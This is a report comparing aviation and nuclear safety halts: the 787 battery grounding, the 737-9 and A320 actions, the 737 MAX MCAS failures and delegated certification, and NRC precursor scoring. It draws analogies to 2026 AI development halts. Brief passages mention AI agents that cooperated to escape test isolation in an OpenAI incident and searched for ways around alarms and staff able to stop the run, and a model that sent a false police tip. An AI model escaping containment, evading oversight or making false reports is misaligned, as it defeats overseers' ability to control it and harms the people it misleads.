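Nobody has established that cause. In November 2014, 19 months after the 787 returned to service, the NTSB traced the Boston fire to a short circuit in one of two cells. It ruled out overcharging and outside heat, but the fire had destroyed the evidence of what caused the short circuit. At GS Yuasa's factory, NTSB investigators saw welding close to open cells, where metal particles could get in, and scanners that could not detect small particles or wrinkles in the cell windings. Either defect can cause a short circuit, but the investigators did not prove that either caused this one. Japan's investigation of the second failure did not isolate a cause either, according to AIN's *Japan Fails To Isolate Cause of 787 Battery Meltdown* (2014).

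If the FAA had required a known root cause before letting the 787 fly again, the aircraft could not have returned to service in 2013 and might still be grounded.

The FAA settled for containing battery failures, and the redesign did not end them. *B788, Boston MA USA, 2013* records that another 787 battery failed on a parked Japan Airlines aircraft on 14 January 2014. Two months later a joint FAA and Boeing team concluded that the 787 "was soundly designed", but this is weak reassurance because the manufacturer took part in the review. That November the NTSB blamed the Boston fire on Boeing's failure to design for the worst effects of a short circuit and on the FAA's failure to notice. The better support for the FAA's decision comes from the NTSB's finding that the tests of the redesigned battery were consistent with its own recommendations on certification.

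### One lost panel on the Boeing 737-9

An Alaska Airlines 737-9 lost a door panel in flight on 5 January 2024, with 171 passengers and six crew on board, according to American Machinist. The FAA responded to this single failure within a day by grounding 171 aircraft, coincidentally the same as the number of passengers.

Alaska had already begun its own checks, and on 6 January it cleared 18 of its 65 aircraft to fly again. Its statement, reproduced in a Flightradar24 timeline, said those 18 had received thorough inspections of the panel during recent heavy maintenance. The FAA's emergency directive of the same day overrode that decision by barring airlines from clearing aircraft on their own judgment. Alaska may well have been right about all 18, but the FAA had not seen what the airline's mechanics had checked or how.

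The FAA also had to decide which aircraft the order should cover. The older 737-900ER has a door panel of identical design. For that aircraft the FAA issued a safety alert, which advises operators but does not bind them, and said it was still evaluating the data. Treating the two models differently made sense if the problem was how Boeing had assembled recent aircraft, rather than the design. The evidence soon pointed to assembly. In February 2024, after the first 737-9s had returned to service, the NTSB reported that four bolts meant to hold the panel in place had been missing.

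The inspections did not depend on that finding, because a mechanic can check that a panel matches its approved design, and fix it if it does not, without knowing what caused the defect. But inspecting the fleet does not correct problems at the factory, which could go on delivering aircraft with other defects.

On 24 January 2024, the day it approved the final inspection method, the FAA separately said it would not let Boeing expand production of the 737 MAX, the family that includes the 737-9. This held output to 38 aircraft a month until October 2025, when the FAA allowed 42. *Boeing moves to advance 737 MAX production rate* (Corry, 2026) put output at between 42 and 47 a month by June 2026, with a backlog of 4,870 orders. Clearing that backlog would take more than ten years at 38 a month and a little under nine at 47.

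Boeing's current target for the 737 MAX is a steady 47 a month. Its chief executive has blamed slow wing production for the delay in reaching that rate, according to Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*, so both the factory and the FAA now limit output. The company wants to reach 52 a month in 2027, according to the headline of CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*. In late November 2026, Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could speed up production and begin deliveries from a new assembly line (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

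The grounding lasted a few weeks, but the FAA has controlled production for almost three years. Passengers barely notice the production controls because aircraft already in service keep flying, but Boeing cannot deliver aircraft, or collect the money for them, as fast as its customers want. The closest parallel among the AI halts of 2026 is Anthropic's delay to the training of its next model, which left existing models available, although Anthropic can end its delay whenever it likes.

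### A software update on the Airbus A320

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air, on its way from Cancún to Newark, when its nose suddenly dropped. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, from the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), reports that the movement lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the pilots diverted to Tampa. These figures come from the US investigators' preliminary findings, which the independent website NTSB Reports (2025) reproduces.

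AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* lists the event as an accident, but the investigators' record classifies it as an incident. The investigators' classification fits Annex 13 better, because nobody was seriously injured and the aircraft had only minor damage. By that classification, the largest of these three actions followed an incident rather than an accident.

The suspected cause was the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which helps control the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and asked airlines to take immediate action. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the FAA made the action compulsory the same day. Airlines had to replace version L104 of the computer with an earlier version, L103+, before the aircraft's next flight.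 They could make up to three flights without passengers to take an aircraft where mechanics could do the work.

The event was mild, but the regulators were concerned about what the same fault could do if it recurred. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, says that in the worst case the computer could move the elevators without a command and overload the aircraft's structure.

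About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. The trade publication ch-aviation pointed out that the A320 had not been grounded as a type, since aircraft without the suspect version could keep flying. In the United States, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) applied to 2,007 aircraft, of which only about 550 were thought to need the change. Those 550 were in effect grounded, because they could not carry passengers until the work was done.

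For most aircraft, airlines reversed a recent software update, which took a few hours at most and could be done between flights. Some older aircraft needed new hardware. The FAA estimated three hours' labour, or $255 per aircraft, but had no figure for the cost of parts. In an update on 1 December, Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the work, so airlines had dealt with more than 98% of the fleet in about three days.

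The explanation has taken much longer. Airbus named solar radiation as a possible trigger, but EASA did not mention radiation in the reasons it gave in July 2026. EASA still called the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". The American investigators reported that Airbus's preliminary assessment had raised a concern about the computer's software design as a possible factor. They sent the computers to Thales, the manufacturer, for examination, and later brought in German investigators advised by Northrop Grumman LITEF, which makes navigation sensors. That suggests they were looking at more than the ELAC.

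Going back to L103+ made sense despite these doubts. If the update had introduced the weakness, undoing the update would remove it, even if nobody could say exactly how radiation or anything else had triggered it. The risk was that the problem lay elsewhere and would remain. EASA still bans L104 in the affected aircraft, but since July it has also let airlines use later versions that Airbus approves.

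### Why one halt lasted days and another lasted months

| | Boeing 787 | Boeing 737-9 | Airbus A320 family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Two battery failures in nine days | One door panel lost in flight | One sudden pitch-down; 22 minor injuries |
| Time to the order | Same day as the second failure | One day | 29 days |
| Aircraft affected | About 50, the whole type | 171, those with the panel | About 6,000, those with the suspect computer version |
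| Condition for return | Redesigned battery in a vented steel enclosure | Inspection and any repairs, by an approved method | Earlier version of the flight computer |
| Time stopped | Over three months | About three weeks before the first returned | Three days or less for most |
| Still unexplained at the return | What caused the short circuits | How the panel had come loose | Whether the computer caused the pitch-down |

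The A320 order came 29 days after the incident, compared with one day for the 737-9, and thousands of aircraft flew with the suspect software in the meantime. The A320 problem was harder to trace. Investigators could see which part of the 737-9 was missing, but Airbus had to work out which component might have caused an unexplained movement lasting a few seconds before anyone could say which aircraft carried it. Once it had, the regulators acted within hours. The FAA's response to the 787 is harder to defend. After the Boston incident, it knew that a battery had burned, that every aircraft in the fleet carried the same type, and that the failure would have been very unlikely if the predicted rate were right, yet it ordered only a review. A second battery failed in flight five days after the FAA announced that review.

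How long the aircraft stayed on the ground depended mainly on whether they could be returned to a known safe condition. A320 operators could go back to the previous version of the computer. Mechanics working on the 737-9 had an approved design to compare each panel with, though Boeing and the FAA needed almost three weeks to agree on how to inspect the panels. The 787 had never flown with any other battery, so Boeing had to design and test something new. Fleet size made much less difference, since the halt that covered the most aircraft was also the shortest.

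The three cases show that a regulator can ground an aircraft, and later let it fly again, without fully knowing what went wrong, provided the remedy does not depend on the missing part of the explanation. They do not prove that a disaster was coming, because nobody can know whether a 787 would have burned in flight or an A320 would have broken up. They are also cases in which regulators did act. Regulators waited far longer with the 737 MAX, grounding it only after two crashes.

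OpenAI's first attempted fix in July 2026 failed that test because it dealt with the damaged server but left the agents free to cooperate and escape again. Isolation that worked however the agents behaved would have been closer to the 787's steel enclosure.

The A320's remedy is more tempting to copy because an AI developer can also replace a model with its predecessor, often within hours. But this works only if the predecessor lacks the fault. Airbus could trace the fault to a particular update, but the false police tip from Claude Haiku 4.5 suggests that some of the behaviour seen in 2026 may predate the latest models.

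## The Boeing 737 MAX: delegated certification and a grounding that came late

The FAA let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying after a crash that killed everyone on board, and grounded it only after a second. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, flight-control software that most 737 MAX pilots had never been told about pushed the nose down because one sensor gave false readings.

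A near miss also preceded the Lion Air crash. The day before, a different crew encountered the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely.

### Who signs for the regulator

In delegated certification, the manufacturer's staff check compliance on the regulator's behalf. For a company of Boeing's size, this is called an Organization Designation Authorization. The FAA authorises the company and approves its procedures manual, and the company then selects, trains and supervises the people who sign off on compliance.

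Once the FAA and Boeing have agreed how to show that a new model meets each rule, the FAA chooses which results to check itself and which to delegate to Boeing. Boeing's design engineers do the work. A different Boeing employee, called an authorised representative or unit member, reviews each delegated result and signs for the FAA. The FAA's own engineers review the rest, audit the delegation system, and issue the type certificate.

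Boeing therefore employs both the engineers who design a system and the people who approve it, much as an AI developer employs the staff who test its models. Unlike those staff, the people who approve Boeing's systems have a legal duty to the regulator. In 2019 an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, counted about 1,500 of them, overseen by an FAA office of about 45 people, many of whom were junior engineers.

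The FAA answered that criticism in writing after a December 2019 hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives. It said that its 45 staff oversee Boeing's system and that Boeing oversees the 1,500 individuals. That description is accurate, but under this design the FAA learns of a problem only if it chose to look at that item or if somebody at Boeing reports it.

The FAA had less to review on the 737 MAX than on a new aircraft, because Boeing applied in January 2012 for an amended type certificate, which covers changes to an approved design. The original 737 dated from 1967. The review for an amended certificate concentrates on what is new. This is a sensible use of scarce engineers as long as the manufacturer describes the new parts accurately. The FAA approved the first MAX on 8 March 2017.

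### MCAS and its single sensor

The MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When the wing met the oncoming air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down without any command from the pilots.

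Two sensors on the fuselage measure that angle, known as the angle of attack, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. If that sensor failed and read too high, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight.

Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. It could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees, and only if a second measurement, of the forces on the aircraft, confirmed the manoeuvre. In 2016, after flight tests revealed a handling problem at low speed too, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the requirement for the second measurement. MCAS could also act again a few seconds after the pilots had corrected it, so one false reading could move the stabiliser repeatedly, by up to 2.5 degrees each time.

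The safety analysis did not keep up with this change. The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. It reproduces Boeing's December 2018 presentation to the FAA, given after the first crash, on the company's own review of its MCAS work. Boeing had identified false sensor data as a possible failure but, citing "engineering judgment", had not analysed it. It had assessed single and multiple failures before the redesign and had not repeated the assessment afterwards. Its hazard table still gave the old limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser. Boeing had also judged repeated activation to be no worse than a single activation.

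Boeing concluded that none of this had broken the rules or its own procedures.

All of these judgments relied on pilots to recognise the fault and stop it. FAA guidance assumes that a crew will react to a runaway stabiliser, one that keeps moving without a command, within four seconds. In a simulator in late 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents. No rule required it to tell the FAA, and it could find no evidence that it had ever done so.

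Pilots did not know that MCAS existed. Boeing removed it from the flight manual and from the list of differences on which airlines based their training, and the FAA agreed. Pilots moving from the older 737 trained without a simulator. Boeing had a commercial reason to avoid simulator training, since without it airlines could move their existing 737 pilots to the MAX cheaply. An alert that should have warned crews when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet, and Boeing kept delivering aircraft after it found out.

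Delegation played a part at two points. In June 2013 an authorised representative agreed with a plan to describe MCAS as part of an older function, which would avoid closer scrutiny and extra training. In 2016 a representative raised a concern with colleagues at Boeing about repeated activation and false sensor data. The company did not change the design enough to deal with it, and the FAA did not hear of it. This second episode is more damaging to the case for delegation, because someone with authority to act for the regulator had seen the flaw that later caused both crashes.

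### The flight of 28 October 2018

On 28 October a mechanic in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX with a refurbished one that gave false readings. On the 90-minute flight to Jakarta that followed, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to hold it up.

A third pilot who happened to be travelling in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to use two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight.

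This was clearly a serious incident under Annex 13's method for classifying incidents. It could credibly have led to an accident, and the last defence was an extra pilot who was not part of the crew. Indonesia's investigators later reached the same conclusion, and the rules required them to investigate serious incidents.

But nobody treated it as one at the time. In the maintenance log, the captain listed the airspeed and altitude warnings and a warning light. He did not mention that the stabiliser had moved by itself, that the crew had cut its power, or that the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, had been active. Mechanics worked on the faults he had listed, and the aircraft flew again the next morning. MCAS activated more than 20 times on that flight before the pilots lost control 13 minutes after take-off, and all 189 people on board died.

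Grounding the fleet on 28 October was never realistic, because one evening was too short for anyone to trace the fault to the design. Keeping that one aircraft on the ground would have been enough to prevent the next day's crash, and this would have required only a fuller log entry, though the captain could hardly have named a system that Boeing had left out of his manual.

### Instructions to pilots instead of a grounding

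The FAA knew within days of the accident roughly what had happened. In written answers to Congress, it said it knew after the accident that a faulty sensor had sent false data to the flight computer, which then used MCAS to lower the nose. It also said it had already decided that the permanent fix was to redesign MCAS by the time it issued its emergency airworthiness directive, which FlightGlobal dates to 7 November.

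The directive restated pilots' existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, including the use of the two cutout switches. It required no changes to the aircraft and did not mention MCAS. Boeing told airlines about the system a few days later.

On 27 November Boeing officials met the American Airlines pilots' union. The Boeing officials denied that MCAS depended on a single point of failure, because they counted the trained pilot as part of the system. One of them guessed that a software fix would take "maybe six weeks-ish". A union official objected that the Lion Air pilots had not known the system was on their aircraft.

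Ali Bahrami, then the FAA's head of aviation safety, defended the same view of pilots in an interview with the committee's staff. He said the discovery that MCAS relied on one sensor had not seriously alarmed him, because the cockpit was designed on the assumption that pilots would intervene. This view has some merit, since every airliner relies on its crew to handle some failures. The cutout switches had saved the flight of 28 October, but only after a third pilot thought of using them.

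John Cox, a former airline captain and accident investigator, told the hearing why the procedure was harder than it looked. He described "pandemonium" as the aircraft left the ground, when the failed sensor set off about seven warnings at once, including the noisy shaking of the control column. He also knew of informal tests in which European and North American pilots had let the aircraft reach a very high speed in the same situation, which weakens the claim that better-trained crews would have coped.

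### What the risk model predicted

On 3 December 2018 the FAA completed a calculation of how many more crashes to expect. It used its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, or TARAM, which the agency applies to faults in aircraft already in service. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) sets out the formula for a fault that strikes at random, whatever the age of the part:

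expected deaths = flight hours remaining × failure rate × conditional probability × severity

The first two terms give the number of times the fault will occur in the remaining life of the fleet. The conditional probability is the chance that an occurrence ends in an accident. Severity is the number of deaths per accident, which the FAA's *TARAM Handbook* calculates from the number of people on board and the share of them who would die.

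In its model of MCAS accidents, the FAA assumed a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft and that a crash would kill everyone on board, plus five people on the ground for every 100 on board. According to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), it also assumed that 99 crews in 100 would follow the directive and react correctly within ten seconds. The model predicted 15.4 fatal accidents and more than 2,900 deaths if Boeing did not fix MCAS.

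The House committee says the FAA's crash prediction covered 30 years, while Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives about 45. The two figures would be consistent if each aircraft flew for 30 years and Boeing delivered the fleet over 15 years.

If the probability that a false activation would cause an accident was simply the assumed one-in-100 chance that the crew would fail, 15.4 accidents correspond to about 1,540 false activations. The result is proportional to that assumption, so if the FAA had assumed that one crew in ten would fail, the same formula would have given 154 accidents.

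Peter DeFazio, who chaired the committee, asked why the FAA had not grounded the MAX as soon as it saw the result. He said that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted at most ten fatal accidents. The MAX figure, though alarming, covered several decades of flying by a fleet that mostly did not exist yet. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019, so the relevant risk for its decision was the risk until then.

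The FAA's figures allow a rough estimate of the chance of another crash before the fix. Their 15.4 accidents among 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years each come to about one per 9,400 aircraft-years. Given the rate of deliveries, the fleet would have averaged about 400 aircraft from December 2018 to July 2019 and flown some 270 aircraft-years. The chance of another crash in that time would therefore have been about 3%, or about 25% if one crew in ten failed.

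A 3% chance of losing an airliner full of people within eight months is high by aviation's standards. If each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year, the risk is about 35 times the limit for new designs, which is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Still, the 3% figure helps to explain how competent people could see a prediction of 15 crashes and decide to wait. They relied on guesses about how crews would react and when the repair would be ready, and the repair took until November 2020.

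There was little evidence for the first guess, a failure rate of 1%. MCAS had misfired on two known flights, and one of those flights had crashed. Neither crew had seen the directive, so their record does not show how later crews would do. Boeing's 2012 simulator test would have helped, but Boeing had not shared it.

The National Academies later found that the FAA's guidance did not explain how to account for uncertainty in TARAM's results. The single figure of 15.4 did not show how much the result depended on the pilots. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* says that the panel made 13 recommendations, but that the FAA declined to discuss the December 2018 analysis with the panel.

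The FAA says in its defence that TARAM is one of several aids to its decisions, and that it had acted before the analysis was finished. Both points are fair. Its process for urgent cases does put initial action before full analysis, but the analysis should then have prompted the agency to ask again whether that action was enough. Staff presented the analysis to the Seattle review board that decides on unsafe conditions, and a Boeing safety engineer observed. On 13 February 2019 the manager of the FAA's Seattle office and Boeing's chief engineer for the MAX signed a schedule for the correction. Bahrami told the committee he had not known the details of the analysis. On 14 February he briefed DeFazio and a colleague, and the FAA described the Lion Air crash as a "one-off".

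In those months the fleet also grew. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes, each with the old software.

### Four days in March 2019

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on the morning of 10 March. Its left angle-of-attack sensor failed soon afterwards, and MCAS activated four times. This crew had the FAA's directive. Flight data show that they used the cutout switches, but by then the aircraft was flying very fast and they could not move the stabiliser by hand. They restored the electrical power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

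China grounded the MAX the next day. By 12 March Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Singapore and others had done the same, and the European Union's regulator followed that evening. They acted without the flight recorders' data, on the evidence that two new aircraft of the same type had crashed within five months, each a few minutes after take-off.

On 11 March, the FAA told foreign regulators that it had no data to draw conclusions from. At 6.10 the following evening, it said its review had found "no systemic performance issues" and no basis for a grounding. It added that no other country's regulator had given it data that would justify one.

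On the morning of 13 March Boeing called Bahrami. Its staff had overlaid the satellite-tracked paths of the two flights, and the paths matched. Investigators had also found a part at the crash site that showed the wing flaps were retracted, and MCAS works only with the flaps up. Bahrami went straight to the FAA's acting head and told him they needed to ground the fleet. Canada had already announced a ban that day. The FAA issued its order at 3 p.m., when the world fleet had 387 aircraft, 74 of them with US airlines.

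Other regulators wanted evidence that the MAX was safe, but the FAA was waiting for evidence that it was unsafe. The FAA's caution would have been easier to defend after a single unexplained crash and with no known fault in the aircraft. By March 2019, however, the agency had known for four months that MCAS could bring down a MAX, had decided that the software needed replacing, and had calculated that the existing software would probably cause more crashes. In 2013 it had grounded the 787 on the day of the second battery failure, though it knew much less about that problem.

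One difference may be that in 2013 nobody could blame the crew. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA and Boeing could point to a procedure that should have worked, pilots who had not carried it out, and an airline with a poor safety record.

### Was delegation to blame?

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, which brought together the FAA, NASA and regulators from nine other jurisdictions, reported in October 2019. It traced much of the failure to the FAA having received information about MCAS in fragments, which went to separate groups, so nobody could easily see what the system had become. The panel recommended that the FAA judge each change by its effect on the whole aircraft. It also found that the FAA had very few experts in how people interact with machines, although this interaction was central to both accidents.

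In one exchange the panel described, FAA staff worried that pilots might need more training because of the combined effect of all the changes to the MAX. Boeing replied that the FAA's guidance did not require anyone to consider combined effects, and the agency eventually accepted this.

The House committee was harsher, accusing Boeing of concealment and the FAA of "grossly insufficient oversight". It also described cases on several Boeing aircraft in which FAA managers had sided with the company against their own technical experts. A draft survey of the FAA's safety staff supports part of this criticism. Of the respondents, 43% thought the agency delegated too much to industry, and 49% did not expect it to act on safety concerns. The committee report's authorship was partisan, but much of it rests on Boeing's and the FAA's own records, which are hard to dismiss.

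Boeing's main defence was that it had complied with the rules. An FAA office reached the same conclusion in a February 2019 draft review, which found no violations but some assumptions that could be improved. The committee thought this made matters worse, because if an aircraft with MCAS as first designed met every requirement, the requirements were inadequate.

The FAA's administrator, Stephen Dickson, told Congress that the certification system was "not broken" (Kerley, Kaji and Vann, 2019, *FAA chief tells lawmakers aircraft certification system 'is not broken'*). The agency pointed to 50 years in which accident rates fell while it delegated more and more work. That record is evidence for delegation, since delegation on this scale would have caused far more crashes if company engineers routinely approved unsafe designs. The FAA also has a practical reason to delegate, because it competes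 with Boeing for the same engineers and could not easily hire another 1,500.

However, a good average is weak evidence of how well the arrangement copes with a new kind of function in which the company has a strong commercial interest, such as MCAS. Closer FAA involvement might not have caught the problems with MCAS either, because the agency's staff accepted several of Boeing's assumptions about pilots. The clearest faults were that Boeing withheld information and that its engineers had no reliable way to raise concerns with the regulator.

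### The repair and the 2020 law

The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. The new MCAS software compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle rises too far, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. Boeing also had to make the disagreement alert work, and pilots had to train in a simulator. The FAA knew more when it cleared the MAX than when it cleared the 787, because investigators knew how both MAX crashes had happened. The long halt also gave engineers time to find other defects, some unrelated to MCAS.

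The next month Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA must approve the individuals who sign on its behalf and assign its own advisers to them. Companies may not interfere with these individuals' work, and the individuals can speak to the FAA directly. The agency may not delegate findings on critical new design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS and face penalties for hiding it.

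These provisions address quite precisely what went wrong in 2013 and 2016, but they do less about the decision to let the MAX keep flying after the Lion Air crash. The law did not require the FAA to ground an aircraft when the agency's own model predicted more fatal accidents.

### Which powers Boeing has regained

In November 2019 the FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAXs, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production faults. The checks for these certificates would not have caught the flaw in MCAS, because they cover individual aircraft and the flaw was in the design. Boeing's staff continued to sign off on much of the design work throughout.

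In September 2025, 20 months after the door-panel blowout, the FAA began to return the power to issue certificates to Boeing. At first, FAA inspectors and Boeing's staff issued them in alternate weeks. *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) reports that, after an eight-month safety review, Boeing regained full authority for all of its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from the week of 20 July 2026. The trial period let the FAA directly compare its own inspections with Boeing's on the same production line, a comparison it had lacked before 2018.

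On 20 October 2026 the FAA approved the MAX 10, the largest version, after what OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) describes as extensive safety reviews and thousands of hours of test flights. The 2020 law would have required a modern crew-alerting system on any airliner certified after 2022. Congress exempted the remaining MAX versions on condition that every MAX receive an additional, calculated source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. The MAX 10's approval triggered these requirements and gave airlines three years to fit both improvements to aircraft already in service. The deadline is therefore October 2029, eleven years after the Lion Air crash.

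## Nuclear plants shut down without an accident

The FAA had no rule for what to do when its own model predicted more crashes of the 737 MAX. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors, has come closer to having one. It scores near misses by the chance that they would have damaged the reactor core, and it bases much of its routine response on such scores. Its shutdown decisions in 1979, 1987 and 2001 depended much more on judgment.

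### Scoring an event by what had already failed

A precursor is an event or condition that completes part of a known path to a severe accident. The NRC set up its precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). Analysts start with a model of the ways a plant's core could overheat. They treat whatever failed in the real event as certain to fail, keep everything else at its usual failure rate, and calculate the chance of core damage.

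An event tree shows how this works. Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply, and its core will overheat only if four more things go wrong: the first diesel generator fails (a 2% chance), the second fails (2%), a steam-driven cooling pump fails (5%), and the crew doesn't restore power in time (20%). These figures are invented, and real models have many more branches. If the failures are independent, the chance of core damage is the product of the four probabilities, and it rises steeply when some of the equipment has already failed.

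| Already failed when the power went | Calculation | Chance of core damage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.2 | 4 in a million |
| One diesel generator | 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.2 | 2 in 10,000 |
| Both diesel generators | 0.05 × 0.2 | 1 in 100 |

In all three cases the core survives and nobody is hurt, but the last is 2,500 times as serious as the first. The NRC counts an event as a precursor if its score is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if its score is at least 1 in 1,000.

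A fault can also count as a precursor if the plant never needed the broken equipment. In these cases, the NRC calculates how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. If the invented plant loses outside power 0.03 times a year and one diesel generator is broken for three months, the increase is 0.03 × 0.25 × (0.0002 − 0.000004), or about 1.5 in a million, which is just enough to count.

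*U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists ten precursors for 2024, including diesel faults of about this length at the Susquehanna and North Anna plants. Plants sent in 165 event reports that year, and the staff screened out 141 at the first stage. A loss of outside power at South Texas 1 scored 4 in a million, the same as the simplest case in the table. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana scored 6 in a million but did not count as a precursor, because the threshold there was 18 in a million. When an event shuts down a reactor, the NRC raises the threshold to the score that the same plant would get for losing its normal cooling, if that is higher.

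The NRC identified 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk, so the number of near misses is a poor measure of danger. At the top of the scale, a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama scored 39%, according to *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the industry.

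Multiplying the probabilities along the branches is valid only if the failures are independent. If a single cause can disable both diesel generators, the chance of losing both is closer to 0.02 than to 0.02 × 0.02. The NRC's models make some allowance for shared causes, but they cannot include a design error that nobody suspects. The method would be even harder to apply to AI. An analyst could draw a tree for OpenAI's July 2026 intrusion, with branches for the isolation of the test, the alarm and the staff who could stop the run. But nobody knows the failure rates, and the failures are far from independent when an agent searches for ways around each barrier.

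### From extra inspection to shutdown

NRC inspectors grade the failings they find by colour, from green (very low safety significance) through white and yellow to red. White starts at roughly the same level of risk as a precursor. The NRC uses these findings and performance data to place each reactor in one of five categories.

Reactors in the first category get only routine inspection, which still takes thousands of hours per reactor. Those with one or two problems of low significance go in the second, where they get extra inspection and follow-up of the repairs. In the third and fourth, inspections become much broader and more senior NRC officials get involved. A plant in the fifth is not allowed to operate. For 2025, the NRC placed 90 of the country's 95 reactors in the first category (Nuclear Engineering International, *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*) and the other five in the second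 (Davies, 2026, *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance*).

This ladder suits problems that a plant can correct while it keeps running. For urgent problems, the NRC can skip the steps and order an immediate shutdown, as it did before the current ladder existed. To restart after a safety shutdown, a plant must complete specific corrective actions to the NRC's satisfaction.

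The NRC has continued the precursor programme and released its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* in June 2026. Aird reports in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* that NRC staff asked to suspend some of the agency's checks on its own inspection system for 2024 and 2025, because a 2024 law on speeding up nuclear power required similar work. The request did not concern the scoring of events.

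### Five reactors and an arithmetic error, 1979

On 13 March 1979 the NRC ordered five reactors to shut down, or stay shut, because of a mistake in a computer program. There had been no earthquake and no equipment had failed. NRC's *Information Notice No. 79-06, Stress Analysis of Safety-Related Piping* (1979) explains the error. Stone & Webster, the engineering firm that designed the plants, had used the program to calculate how earthquakes would strain their pipes. When the program combined the effects of shaking in different directions, it let positive and negative forces cancel out. For forces of 4 and −3, it gave a total of 1. Accepted methods give 5 (the square root of the sum of the squares) or 7 (the sum of the sizes).

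The mistake came to light by chance. In 1978 engineers at the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania rechecked some pipes, partly because a supplier's drawings had given the wrong weight for six-inch valves. The plant's owner reported excessive stresses to the NRC in October, then said in November that the report was wrong. An NRC inspector kept visiting and telephoning, and on 8 March 1979 the NRC's staff learned the real cause. Beaver Valley shut down the next day. The other four reactors were FitzPatrick in New York, Maine Yankee, and Surry 1 and 2 in Virginia. Because Beaver Valley had already shut down and Surry 2 was down for repairs, the orders stopped at most three running reactors.

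Harold Denton, the NRC's director of reactor regulation, gave the running plants 48 hours to shut down. In the Surry orders, Denton (1979) argued that the error could be widespread enough to undermine the plants' backup safety systems. One earthquake might break a cooling pipe and also disable the emergency cooling meant to deal with the break. Multiplying the small probabilities of the two failures, as if they were independent, would have badly understated that risk.

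Denton told Congress that the chance of an earthquake stronger than a plant was designed for was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year at each site. Surry 1 remained under its order for 162 days, so the chance during the shutdown was between about 1 in 2,300 and 1 in 23,000. Core damage was less likely, since the pipes might have held. But because of the error, a weaker and more common earthquake might also have been enough. At Beaver Valley, about 5% of the calculated stresses and loads might have exceeded their limits in shaking less than half as strong as the design allowed for, according to NRC's *Responses to Questions in June 26, 1979 Letter from Senator Gary Hart*.

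Stone & Webster's witnesses proposed milder measures than a shutdown, but the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, rejected them in a letter to Congress (NRC, 1979). He wrote that running at lower power would not reduce the pressure and temperature in the pipes, that nobody could forecast earthquakes well enough to keep watch for them, and that extra staff would do little to help a plant survive one.

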